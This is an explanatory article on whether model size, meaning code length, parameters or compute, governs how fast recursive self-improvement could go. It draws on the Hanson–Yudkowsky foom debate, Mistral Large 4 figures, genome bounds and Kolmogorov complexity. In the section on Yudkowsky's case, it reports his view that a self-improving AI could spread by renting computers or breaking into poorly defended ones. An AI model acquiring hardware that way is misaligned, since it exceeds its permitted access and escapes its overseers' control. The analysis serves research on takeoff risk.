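# How model size bears on the speed of recursive self-improvement in AI systems

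## What model size means and how an AI system could improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether, and how sharply, this could accelerate progress in AI. Part of the answer depends on size, which can mean the length of the program, the number of values a model stores, or the amount of hardware needed to train and run it. A small system is quick to copy and takes little computing power to test, but it may not be capable enough to do the research.

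The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

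Good's premises are about what the machine can do and don't specify how quickly it can do it. A machine that can design a better one might take a week or ten years to do so, and each successor might be a smaller improvement than the last. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a loop of self-improvement, but a much weaker reason to expect that loop to be fast.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the last. Ord uses the term recursive self-improvement broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether a system modifies its own files or builds an entirely new successor, and whether the improvement explodes or soon fizzles out. By this definition, the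 process has already begun in a modest way, and the open question is how fast it can go. Writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the takeoff, and describe it as hard or fast if it takes days to months.

### Training, running and changing a model

Most of the systems now in question are language models, which are neural networks that predict text. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It does this by multiplying and adding with a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights.

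Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A program feeds the network text, compares each prediction with the token that followed, works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the prediction, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. After training on enough text, which for large models means trillions of tokens, the network can write, translate and program.

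Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers count arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic used to run it.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model to change its behaviour or strengthen a skill. Much of this later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the French company Mistral built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for this purpose, with problems in mathematics,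 programming and finding security flaws.

A model alone only outputs tokens. The scaffold is the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the output to the text the model reads next. With a scaffold, the model can run an experiment, look at the result and try again.

An AI system working on better AI could therefore change several things. It could rewrite the scaffold, with immediate effect. It could write new practice tasks and fine-tune a model on them. Or it could alter the source code, the human-readable program that defines, trains and runs the model, and then train a successor from random parameters. Rewriting the parameters one by one is less promising, because a large model has hundreds of billions of them and nobody can tell what most of them do. Ord lists some minor existing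 examples of AI assistance. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better algorithms for adjusting parameters during training, which is a change to source code. In 2022 others used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. By 2026 AI systems were helping to write the code of new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

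### Four kinds of size

People who call an AI system "small" or "large" may mean the length of its source code, the number of parameters it stores, the memory and arithmetic needed to run a copy, or the arithmetic needed to train it. These quantities can differ enormously, and one can grow while another stays the same. Mistral Large 4, a language model that Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can now download its weights.

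Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion stored parameters, of which 52 billion, about 5 per cent, are active, meaning that the model uses them to produce any one token. (At the time of the preview, Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gave the active figure as 49 to 52 billion.) The active figure is smaller because the model is a mixture of experts. Large parts of the network consist of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The model has 128 experts, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that four of them work at each step, together with one that is always on.

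The memory needed to hold the parameters depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes. Rounding each number more coarsely shrinks the file, and several versions are available. The file sizes below come from Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) and Vincent Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, an article for the French site Mac4Ever.

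| Bits per parameter | Size by simple multiplication | Size of the available files |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.05 TB | over 1 TB |
| 4 | 525 GB | about 610 GB |
| 2 | 263 GB | 298 to 378 GB |
| 1 | 131 GB | 233 GB |

The files are larger than the simple product because compressed formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. Outside developers made the 1-bit and 2-bit versions, and Lautier notes that nobody has publicly measured how much quality they lose. So the 233-gigabyte file is poor evidence that a model of the same ability can be that small.

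Running a copy takes both memory and arithmetic, which depend on different counts of parameters. Memory depends on the total, because the next token may need any expert and so all of them must be kept in memory. For the 4-bit version, Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. A heavily compressed version fits on one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, where Spider's Web reports about 15 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware reports 116 tokens per second for the preview on Mistral's own servers.

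Arithmetic depends on the active parameters. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the usual estimate is two FLOP per active parameter. For Mistral Large 4, which has 52 billion active parameters, that comes to about 100 billion FLOP per token. (Very long texts add to this, because the model also has to relate each new token to the earlier ones.) If all 1.05 trillion parameters were active, it would need about 2.1 trillion FLOP per token, some twenty times as much. Because memory and arithmetic depend on different parameter counts, a single count is a poor measure of the computing resources a model needs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, needs about 50% more memory than Mistral Large 4 but slightly less arithmetic per token.

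Training a model takes far more arithmetic than running it. Each token of text takes about three times as much in training, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to find the adjustment for every parameter, and training covers trillions of tokens. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips over roughly two months, according to Tom's Hardware. If each chip sustained 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a plausible rate for this generation of hardware, the total was about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The assumed rate could easily be off by a factor of two. The same amount of arithmetic would be enough to generate roughly 200 trillion tokens with the finished model.

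This was a small cluster by industry standards. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many chips and that the largest competitors have between several hundred thousand and a million. The comparison is rough, because he was making a case for his company's efficiency and because competitors don't use all their chips on one model.

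The source code used to train a model is tiny compared with the model's parameters. Companies that publish weights seldom publish the full training program, but simple open versions exist for older models. One is nanoGPT, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training models of the GPT-2 type, which OpenAI introduced in 2019. Its documentation describes a model definition of about 300 lines and a training loop of about 300 more, which together take up a few tens of kilobytes. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, which take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each, several thousand times as much space as the code.

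The same 300-line definition also covers the largest GPT-2 model, which has more than twelve times as many parameters. Only a few settings change, such as the number of layers and their width. Code length is therefore nearly independent of parameter count. A programmer can make a network ten times larger by changing a number, and training supplies the extra content. Six hundred lines understate the full program, though, because the nanoGPT code relies on PyTorch, a much longer general library for neural networks. A company that trains on thousands of chips also needs much more software to prepare data, divide the work and recover from hardware failures.

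### Where size could affect speed

Size could affect how easily anyone finds a seed AI, a first system that can start the process of self-improvement. If a short program is enough, one team might find it well before anyone else and with little warning. If the seed needs a great many separately built parts, progress is more likely to come in pieces from many groups. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. Training compute also matters, because a good idea that fits into 600 lines is of limited use to a group that cannot afford to test it at the scale where it works.

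Size could also govern how long each improvement takes. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time. Mistral Large 4 gives some sense of the range for present-day models. Training it from scratch took about two months, and the additional reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights took three weeks. By Mistral's figures, as Lautier reports them, those three weeks of training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent. The parameter count stayed the same, so a model can get considerably better without getting bigger. These durations come from a company with human staff and a fixed number of chips. They exclude the earlier research, and more hardware or better methods could shorten them.

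Model size also affects how many copies can work on the next system. At four chips per copy, the 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 could hold 950 copies of the 4-bit version after training. Ord describes total AI labour as the compute available multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. An AI system could therefore speed up research by making its successor run on less compute, even if the successor were no more intelligent. A model that needed half the arithmetic for the same work would do twice as much on the same chips.

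These effects can oppose one another. Suppose a developer doubles a model's active parameters, and the larger model is better at research. Each token now requires twice the arithmetic, so the same chips produce about half as many tokens of research, and training on the same amount of text takes about twice as long. Whether the larger model speeds up self-improvement depends on how much better it is at finding improvements.

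## The early debate: a short program or a large store of knowledge

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main disputants over fast takeoff, wrote a long series of posts for the blog Overcoming Bias about the possibility, which they called "foom". They argued about program design and knowledge far more than about chips or parameters. They debated again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript.

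Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought machine intelligence would transform the economy, and neither claimed to know in which decade it would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become far more capable than anything else in the world by improving itself over weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many AIs and firms to improve together, selling and copying one another's advances, so that no single project got far ahead.

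Much of the disagreement was about whether a thinking system's ability comes mostly from its architecture or its content. Architecture is the system's general design, including how it learns, stores information and searches for answers. Content is the particular knowledge it holds, such as the facts of chemistry or the working habits of a profession. A short program could be a seed AI if architecture is the main source of ability, but if content is, a capable system needs a large store of knowledge that somebody or something has to supply.

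### Yudkowsky's case for a compact design

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, it stays the same every year and the total received grows linearly, as y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the income is proportional to the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, as e<sup>mt</sup>. Yudkowsky argued that human researchers resemble the owner who spends the interest, because their discoveries don't change the design of their brains. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself and use its improved memory on the next problem.

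Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement could stall. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code once and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but it gains nothing more by repeating the process. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, revised its own rules of thumb, including some of its rules for revising rules, but soon ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to explode, because progress at a familiar pace would require the gains from each round to shrink at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

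In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the turning point would come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it as well as its own source code. He also thought that hardware was far ahead of theory, so a good design could quickly expand onto many more computers by renting them or breaking into poorly defended ones. He considered a tenfold increase in the AI's rate of improvement a large acceleration, even if it took 10,000 times the computing power.

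In the 2011 debate he estimated that about ten insights separated existing programs from a superhuman one, though he allowed that one or two important ones might be enough. A small team could hope to find that many. His employer, then called the Singularity Institute, was raising money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI.

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that m in the equation can take any value, so growth can be slow, fast or anything in between, and the argument needs an estimate of m. Another asked how Yudkowsky could consider a gradual takeoff unlikely while also holding that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, since an astronomer can estimate how small a region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path. This is a fair answer, but only if human-paced growth is a small part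 of the range of possibilities. His evidence for that was the history of evolution and of human technology, neither of which involved an AI doing research.

### Hanson's case for accumulated knowledge

Hanson asked why a self-improving AI project should do better than people who had already tried to build tools for building tools. His example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computer tools to make better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart save the project, because useful tools also require "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and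 users.

He then listed conditions that let the best competitor in a field pull far ahead. One was what he called lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Competitors stay closer together when they can see one another's work, follow common standards or need parts from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own further work. He thought Engelbart's team had too little of it. So they largely agreed about what would let one competitor pull far ahead, but disagreed about whether AI would meet those conditions.

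Hanson's favourite example of the content approach was Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984. Its staff write common knowledge as formal statements relating concepts, for instance that Bob works as an engineer, and a program called an inference engine draws conclusions from them. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, so he thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and ask questions for itself. Lenat (1995) believed Cyc was approaching this point and had high hopes for the next ten years. In December 2008 Hanson still found Lenat's theory plausible and praised the size of the collection, though he saw little in Cyc to suggest human-level AI was close.

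Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance. He suggested replacing all the English names in its database with meaningless labels and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play exactly as well after such a change, but he argued that Cyc would be left with some simple mathematics and no knowledge of the real world.

One possible defence of Cyc is that its labels could have a definite meaning even without their English names, because only one set of things in the world might fit all the relations in a large enough network of statements. But working out that meaning would take a very capable reader, so the ability would lie more in the reader's design than in the database. Similarly, a book of Go problems helps a person who can read it and practise, but in 2008 nobody could turn the large literature on Go into a program that played like a strong amateur.

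In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson reduced the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, meaning how powerful each one is. For Yudkowsky's scenario to work, one team must find a powerful insight and build an AI around it. That AI must then keep finding new insights faster than all the other teams that share their results. Within weeks, it must go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world put together. Its silicon hardware and editable code would not give it this lead, since every competing AI would have them too.

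Yudkowsky had offered several reasons to expect such insights, including the difference between humans and chimpanzees. People who do well at one kind of mental task also tend to do well at others, which could mean that the tasks rely on a common mechanism. People also make systematic errors in reasoning, which a better design might avoid. Hanson replied that a general resource in brain chemistry could explain the correlation without any special architecture, and that people may make errors because their brains trade accuracy for speed and lower resource use.

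To support his view, Hanson cited research on innovation, which finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers usually recognised a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. Recent successes such as Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, had combined many small contributions, and cheaper hardware had made old methods work better. He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". By then he had become less confident about Cyc, which had a lot of content but did not learn fast. He wrote that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

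### From the length of the code to the speed of takeoff

Neither man said how long he expected the first self-improving program to be, so it is hard to tell how much they disagreed. A more explicit version of the argument compares two program lengths. If a seed AI fits into 500 lines of Python, there is little room for a long series of small improvements by different groups, and progress probably depends on a few ideas. The program might perform badly until somebody finds the last of them and then improve sharply. If the shortest workable seed needs gigabytes of source code, no single team is likely to write all of it at once. Parts would appear over years, in many places, and each would add a little.

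At 40 characters a line, 500 lines take up 20 kilobytes, while one gigabyte of code is 25 million lines, or 50,000 times as many. A programmer who writes 10,000 finished lines a year would need 2,500 years to write a gigabyte. An organisation could shorten this by employing thousands of programmers, but competitors would still have time to notice and to build and sell parts of their own.

The argument's weak point is the inference that if the program is short, progress will be sudden. A short program can be very hard to find. The 300 lines that define the network in nanoGPT use ideas that researchers worked out over decades, through many failed experiments that don't appear in the code. People can also improve a short program gradually, one line at a time. And a program that is easy to write may still take a long time to learn anything.

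A takeoff could be fast or slow whether most of a system's complexity is in its architecture or in what it learns.

| Where most of the complexity lies | How takeoff could be fast | How takeoff could be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The system barely works until the last part is in place | Each part adds a modest gain as soon as someone builds it |
| Learned content | The AI absorbs millions of books and a vast stock of video in a day | The largest computers can barely run the learning method, and it slows down as it learns more |

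A better measure for this purpose may be how much human work each new subject requires. If programmers have to add a great deal of knowledge by hand for each of medicine, law and engineering, different firms will probably specialise and trade, as Hanson expected. If the same program can learn all three, one team with a good idea could very quickly build something widely useful. The program might still need an enormous amount of computing power, even if it is short.

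The boundary between architecture and content is also blurry. A programmer who designs a data structure for one task changes the architecture, but also puts knowledge about that task into it. Code length is therefore some evidence of how many separate parts people must write, but it is poor evidence of how hard those parts are to discover and even poorer evidence of how long learning takes.

### How deep learning changed the dispute

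Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, combined short code, as in GPT-2, with a huge store of knowledge in the parameters. Training extracted this knowledge from text, images or practice, so nobody had to type it in.

A commenter, luzr, came close to predicting this under *Hard Takeoff*. He thought that an AI's working code would be fairly small and that people would already have optimised it well, leaving the AI little to gain by rewriting it. He expected most of the mind to be a vast collection of learned coefficients and connections. The AI might understand these as poorly as people understand their brains, though it could still build a better successor. Another commenter answered that for an AI, improving itself and building a new AI are much the same. The results may be similar, but the time required is very different. A programmer can change a line of code in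 seconds, whereas training a large network from scratch can take weeks or months.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Modern language models don't depend on its database, and they can do far more than Cyc can. Hanson had also thought that AIs that could use Cyc's orderly statements should be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Instead, developers trained language models on enormous amounts of ordinary writing, without needing a hand-built database first.

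Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed further support for his position from AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days it played better than any human, and it became the strongest version so far. Yudkowsky thought a simple general method had made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary.

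Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch because its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with a clear result. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and a far larger range of actions, began by training on human games.

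Language models are a better test because they cover many subjects. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that much the same was true of GPT-2 and its larger 2020 successor, GPT-3. Both used a simple standard design, the transformer, and a great deal of computing power, and he wrote that they beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task. This supports the idea that one compact architecture can serve many fields.

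The same models also support Hanson's view, because their ability depends on a very large amount of human writing. Yudkowsky had expected a good architecture to need much less existing human knowledge. Language models get their breadth from that knowledge, and developers work hard to choose the mixture of books, code and web pages. But Hanson was too pessimistic in expecting people to accumulate machine-readable knowledge slowly. Once the writing is in digital form, a training run can absorb a large part of it in months.

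Hanson did clearly better on computing power. During the debate, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. The deep learning boom is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used to train machine-learning systems doubled about every six months. Anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky's view would have found this growth very surprising.

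His defenders can reply that the growth reflects what researchers didn't know. If researchers in 2008 had had the modern papers but not the modern chips, they might have made rapid progress and built better hardware once they had a use for it. The chips alone might have helped less, or they might have led researchers to the same methods by experiment. Nobody can test this, but a better method can't speed anything up until someone finds it, so a forecast has to account for the hardware researchers need during the search.

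Hanson was also closer to right about whether developers would share their advances. Yudkowsky had seen so many incompatible designs at AI conferences that he expected one system's improvements to be of little use to another. Hanson thought the variety was typical of an immature technology and would shrink. It did, and transformers now handle text, images and speech, so an improvement to the transformer can help many competitors at once. Yudkowsky's point still holds in part, because what a model has already learned is harder to share. Developers can average the parameters of two models that began from the same trained network and get a useful result, but two models trained separately usually store their knowledge in different ways.

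The record is less clear on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's account. The transformer is a simple idea with very wide effects, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's. The answer depends partly on whether one counts only the ideas in the final design or all the work that made it succeed. The first version of a new system often contains awkward fixes that later turn out to be unnecessary.

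Overall, Yudkowsky was closer to right about how short and general the program could be, and Hanson about how much content and hardware it would need. The need for content and hardware matters more for the speed of takeoff. A small team may be able to write the code, but it also needs enough data and chips to test it, and a useful improvement may soon reach its competitors. This makes a takeoff from one cheap computer in a basement less plausible, but it is much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff inside a company that already has the data and chips.

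In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson later proposed using data to settle part of the question. He asked those who believe AI is unusual to assemble a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, and to show that gains in some kinds of AI software are larger, more general and more uneven than gains elsewhere. Such data could be used to estimate the probability that one small team captures much of the power and value of advanced AI, which Hanson put above zero.

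## How short the program for an intelligent system could be

A human brain can learn languages, sciences and trades, and it grows from a single cell containing one person's genome. The genome's size is therefore some guide to how much inherited information a general learner needs. DNA has four kinds of base, so recording each position takes 2 bits. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which come to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

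The useful part of the genome may be much smaller. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compresses the genome to about 50 million bytes by removing repetition, then assigns half of that to the brain. At 40 characters a line, 25 million bytes is about 600,000 lines of code. His *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, gives only 23 million bytes for the whole genome, citing a sequence called ALU that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Lossless compression can't produce either figure. It usually shrinks DNA by only about a fifth, because the repeats have mutated and are no longer identical. Getting down to 50 million bytes requires discarding sequences that are assumed to do nothing.

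Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much of the genome could be meaningful. In mammals, copying errors change about one base in 100 million per generation. Most errors that have any effect are harmful, and selection removes them only when their carriers die or fail to reproduce. Yudkowsky assumed that each harmful mutation eliminates one carrier, however mild it is, because a mild mutation spreads to more animals before it kills one. He also assumed that selection eliminates about half of each generation. With 100 million meaningful bases, each offspring has about one new error in them, roughly as many as selection of that strength can remove. With more meaningful bases, harmful errors would accumulate. At 2 bits per base, the limit of 100 million bases is 25 megabytes.

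The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this confused two senses of information. In his comments on the post, he imagined a programmer who generates most of a program's code at random and can correct at most K bits of it. Far more than K bits of the finished program might do something useful. He withdrew the objection after rereading the post, because Yudkowsky's limit was on how many bases selection can protect from copying errors, however those bases first arose. In Aaronson's simple model of the problem, someone corrects one wrong bit in a long string at every step, and two random bits then flip. If a fraction p of the bits are wrong, the two flips add 2(1 − 2p) wrong bits on average and the correction removes one, so the string settles at p = 1/4. The only way Aaronson could see to avoid this was for the genome to contain a global error-correcting code, which he thought unlikely.

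Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the calculation and did not get the expected result. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the calculation also failed because one death can remove many harmful mutations at once, since the animals with the most mutations are the most likely to die. If the average animal has N harmful mutations, the number varies between animals by about √N, and eliminating the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √N. A genome of G meaningful bases gains G × 10<sup>−8</sup> errors per generation, and selection could remove at most √G. The two are equal when G = 10<sup>16</sup>, over three million times the length of the human genome.

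That number is no better as an estimate, since it assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the least fit. There may still be a limit on how much information selection can maintain in a genome, and Watkins calculates one for simple models of sexual and asexual reproduction in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. But the figure of 25 megabytes is no longer supported, and Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite the calculation behind it. By 2011 he was relying on the view that at least 90 per cent of the genome is junk, which would leave at most 75 megabytes (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*). The raw figure of 750 megabytes doesn't depend on any theory of selection or junk.

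### What the genome leaves out

The biologist PZ Myers rejects the whole approach in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argues that the genome starts a process in which many later interactions add information, so the genome's size does not limit the complexity of the result. He compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must contain very little information.

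Whether this invalidates the bound depends on where the added information comes from. Some comes from chance. Identical twins start with the same genome and end up with different wiring, but both brains work, so a program could use a random number generator instead. Some comes from the laws of chemistry, which are the same for every organism. The rest comes from experience, which a learning program would receive as input. Myers is right that the genome's size does not measure the information in an adult brain or explain how the brain works. But a short program can still start a learner whose later state would take far more space to describe.

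A more serious objection is that DNA cannot grow into an organism without a cell. It needs an egg with membranes, protein-making machinery and mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Mitochondrial DNA has only about 16,600 base pairs, or 4 kilobytes, but the arrangement of the other parts is much harder to measure. In computing terms, the genome is code for one particular machine, and running it on another would also require an emulator. So 750 megabytes is an upper bound only for a program that living cells can execute. An equivalent Python program could be longer, although it could also leave out the genome's instructions for livers and skin.

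The womb supplies essential food, warmth and hormones, but these probably vary too much to hold hundreds of megabytes of exact instructions. Culture does supply a great deal of information, and a child who hears no language at the right age may never learn one properly. An AI would get the equivalent from training data, so the human need for culture doesn't show that the program itself must be long.

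*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a 1950 passage in which Alan Turing made the same division. He proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. On that estimate, a short program could still take many years to become useful.

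A short program might still be hard to find. One commenter on the 2011 transcript wrote that a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than a petabyte containing ten insights and many descriptions of parts.

### Growing a network from a small set of rules

The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections among about 100 billion neurons. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2<sup>37</sup> is a little over 100 billion. A complete list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, some 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts this mismatch, which biologists call the genomic bottleneck, at six orders of magnitude or more. So the genome has to contain rules for growing connections, and *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that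 such rules should produce reusable modules more often than separate circuits for each task.

Researchers have imitated this by training a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. In one method, each neuron in the large network has a short label, and the small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each, with a million connections between them. With 10-bit labels and 50 units in its middle layer, the small network needs only about 1,100 parameters. Training adjusts these parameters without storing the million weights separately.

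*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared this approach with direct training of a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so has a memory. One task was parity, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The other was delayed match-to-sample, remembering one stimulus and comparing it with another. On both tasks, the generated weights performed as well as the directly trained ones and were far more compressible. This shows that a network can have many more connections than there are parameters in the rules that generate them, but neither task requires much knowledge of the world.

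Knowledge of the world seems much harder to compress. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, report that researchers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, although the code for such a network takes fewer than 100 lines. The paper explains this with the example that people know balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, facts that no short rule generates.

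*Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a post on the SL4 mailing list, roughly estimated that a brain learns 10<sup>9</sup> bits of knowledge (125 megabytes) with only 10<sup>7</sup> bits of genetic information (1.25 megabytes). The post gives no derivation, and its genetic figure is far below the others, but having more learned knowledge than genetic information agrees with what happened in deep learning.

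### Kolmogorov complexity

Computer scientists have an exact measure of how short a program could be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. In the notation of Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, with U standing for a fixed general-purpose computer and |q| for the length of a program q,

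K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

A string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate has very low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters can produce it by printing "01" 500,000 times. A string of a million coin flips, recorded as 0s and 1s, almost certainly has no such pattern, so the shortest program that prints it has to include the flips themselves and is about a million bits long. A random string is therefore as complex as a string of its length can be, which is not what "complex" means in everyday use. A detailed picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal with endless swirls, has low complexity because a one-line equation generates it.

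The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another. The interpreter is small compared with a long program, but it could be many times larger than a 300-byte one, so the choice of language matters to whether a seed AI could fit into 300 bytes.

Any program that prints a given string sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that does so. Proving that no shorter program exists is generally impossible, because checking the shorter candidates would mean running them, and no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. The length of a working seed AI would likewise be an upper bound on the minimum, and a much shorter one might still exist.

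Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so it is a poor guide to the speed of a takeoff. Two programs of the same length count equally even if one prints its answer in a second and the other needs longer than the age of the universe.

### Short definitions with impossible running times

AIXI is the best-known example of a short definition of intelligence that nobody can run. The definition fits into one equation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. At every step, it considers all the programs that might be generating its environment and rejects those that do not reproduce what it has observed so far. It weights each remaining program by 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Then it chooses the action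 with the highest expected total reward. The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some run forever without producing the next observation. A limited version is computable if it considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, but each decision then takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × t steps. For programs of up to 125 bytes (1,000 bits), 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>.

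Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, speculates that self-improving systems with different origins would all converge on a computable approximation of AIXI, because each would shrink its source code to run faster. AIXI itself is a good reason to doubt this, since shorter code is often slower. Programmers regularly make a program longer to speed it up, for example by storing results that it would otherwise have to recalculate.

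Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be both short and universal. His predictor is given the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and must predict the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

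For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p cannot learn. A program runs p to get its first prediction, outputs the opposite symbol, feeds that symbol back to p, and repeats these steps forever, so p is wrong every time. The program consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the complexity of its sequence is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity greater than n, so K(p) + c > n.

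A very general AI may still not need a very long program, because the requirement to learn every sequence is extremely demanding. A tiny predictor can learn some sequences of enormous complexity. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The sequences that require a long predictor take so long to compute that no practical machine could generate much of them.

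The short predictor works by brute force. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each and looks for one whose output matches them. After 100 symbols, this takes about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps. So Legg's theorem does not set a useful minimum length for the code of a real AI. A practical system needs additional structure or knowledge mainly to avoid this search, and training can supply much of it.

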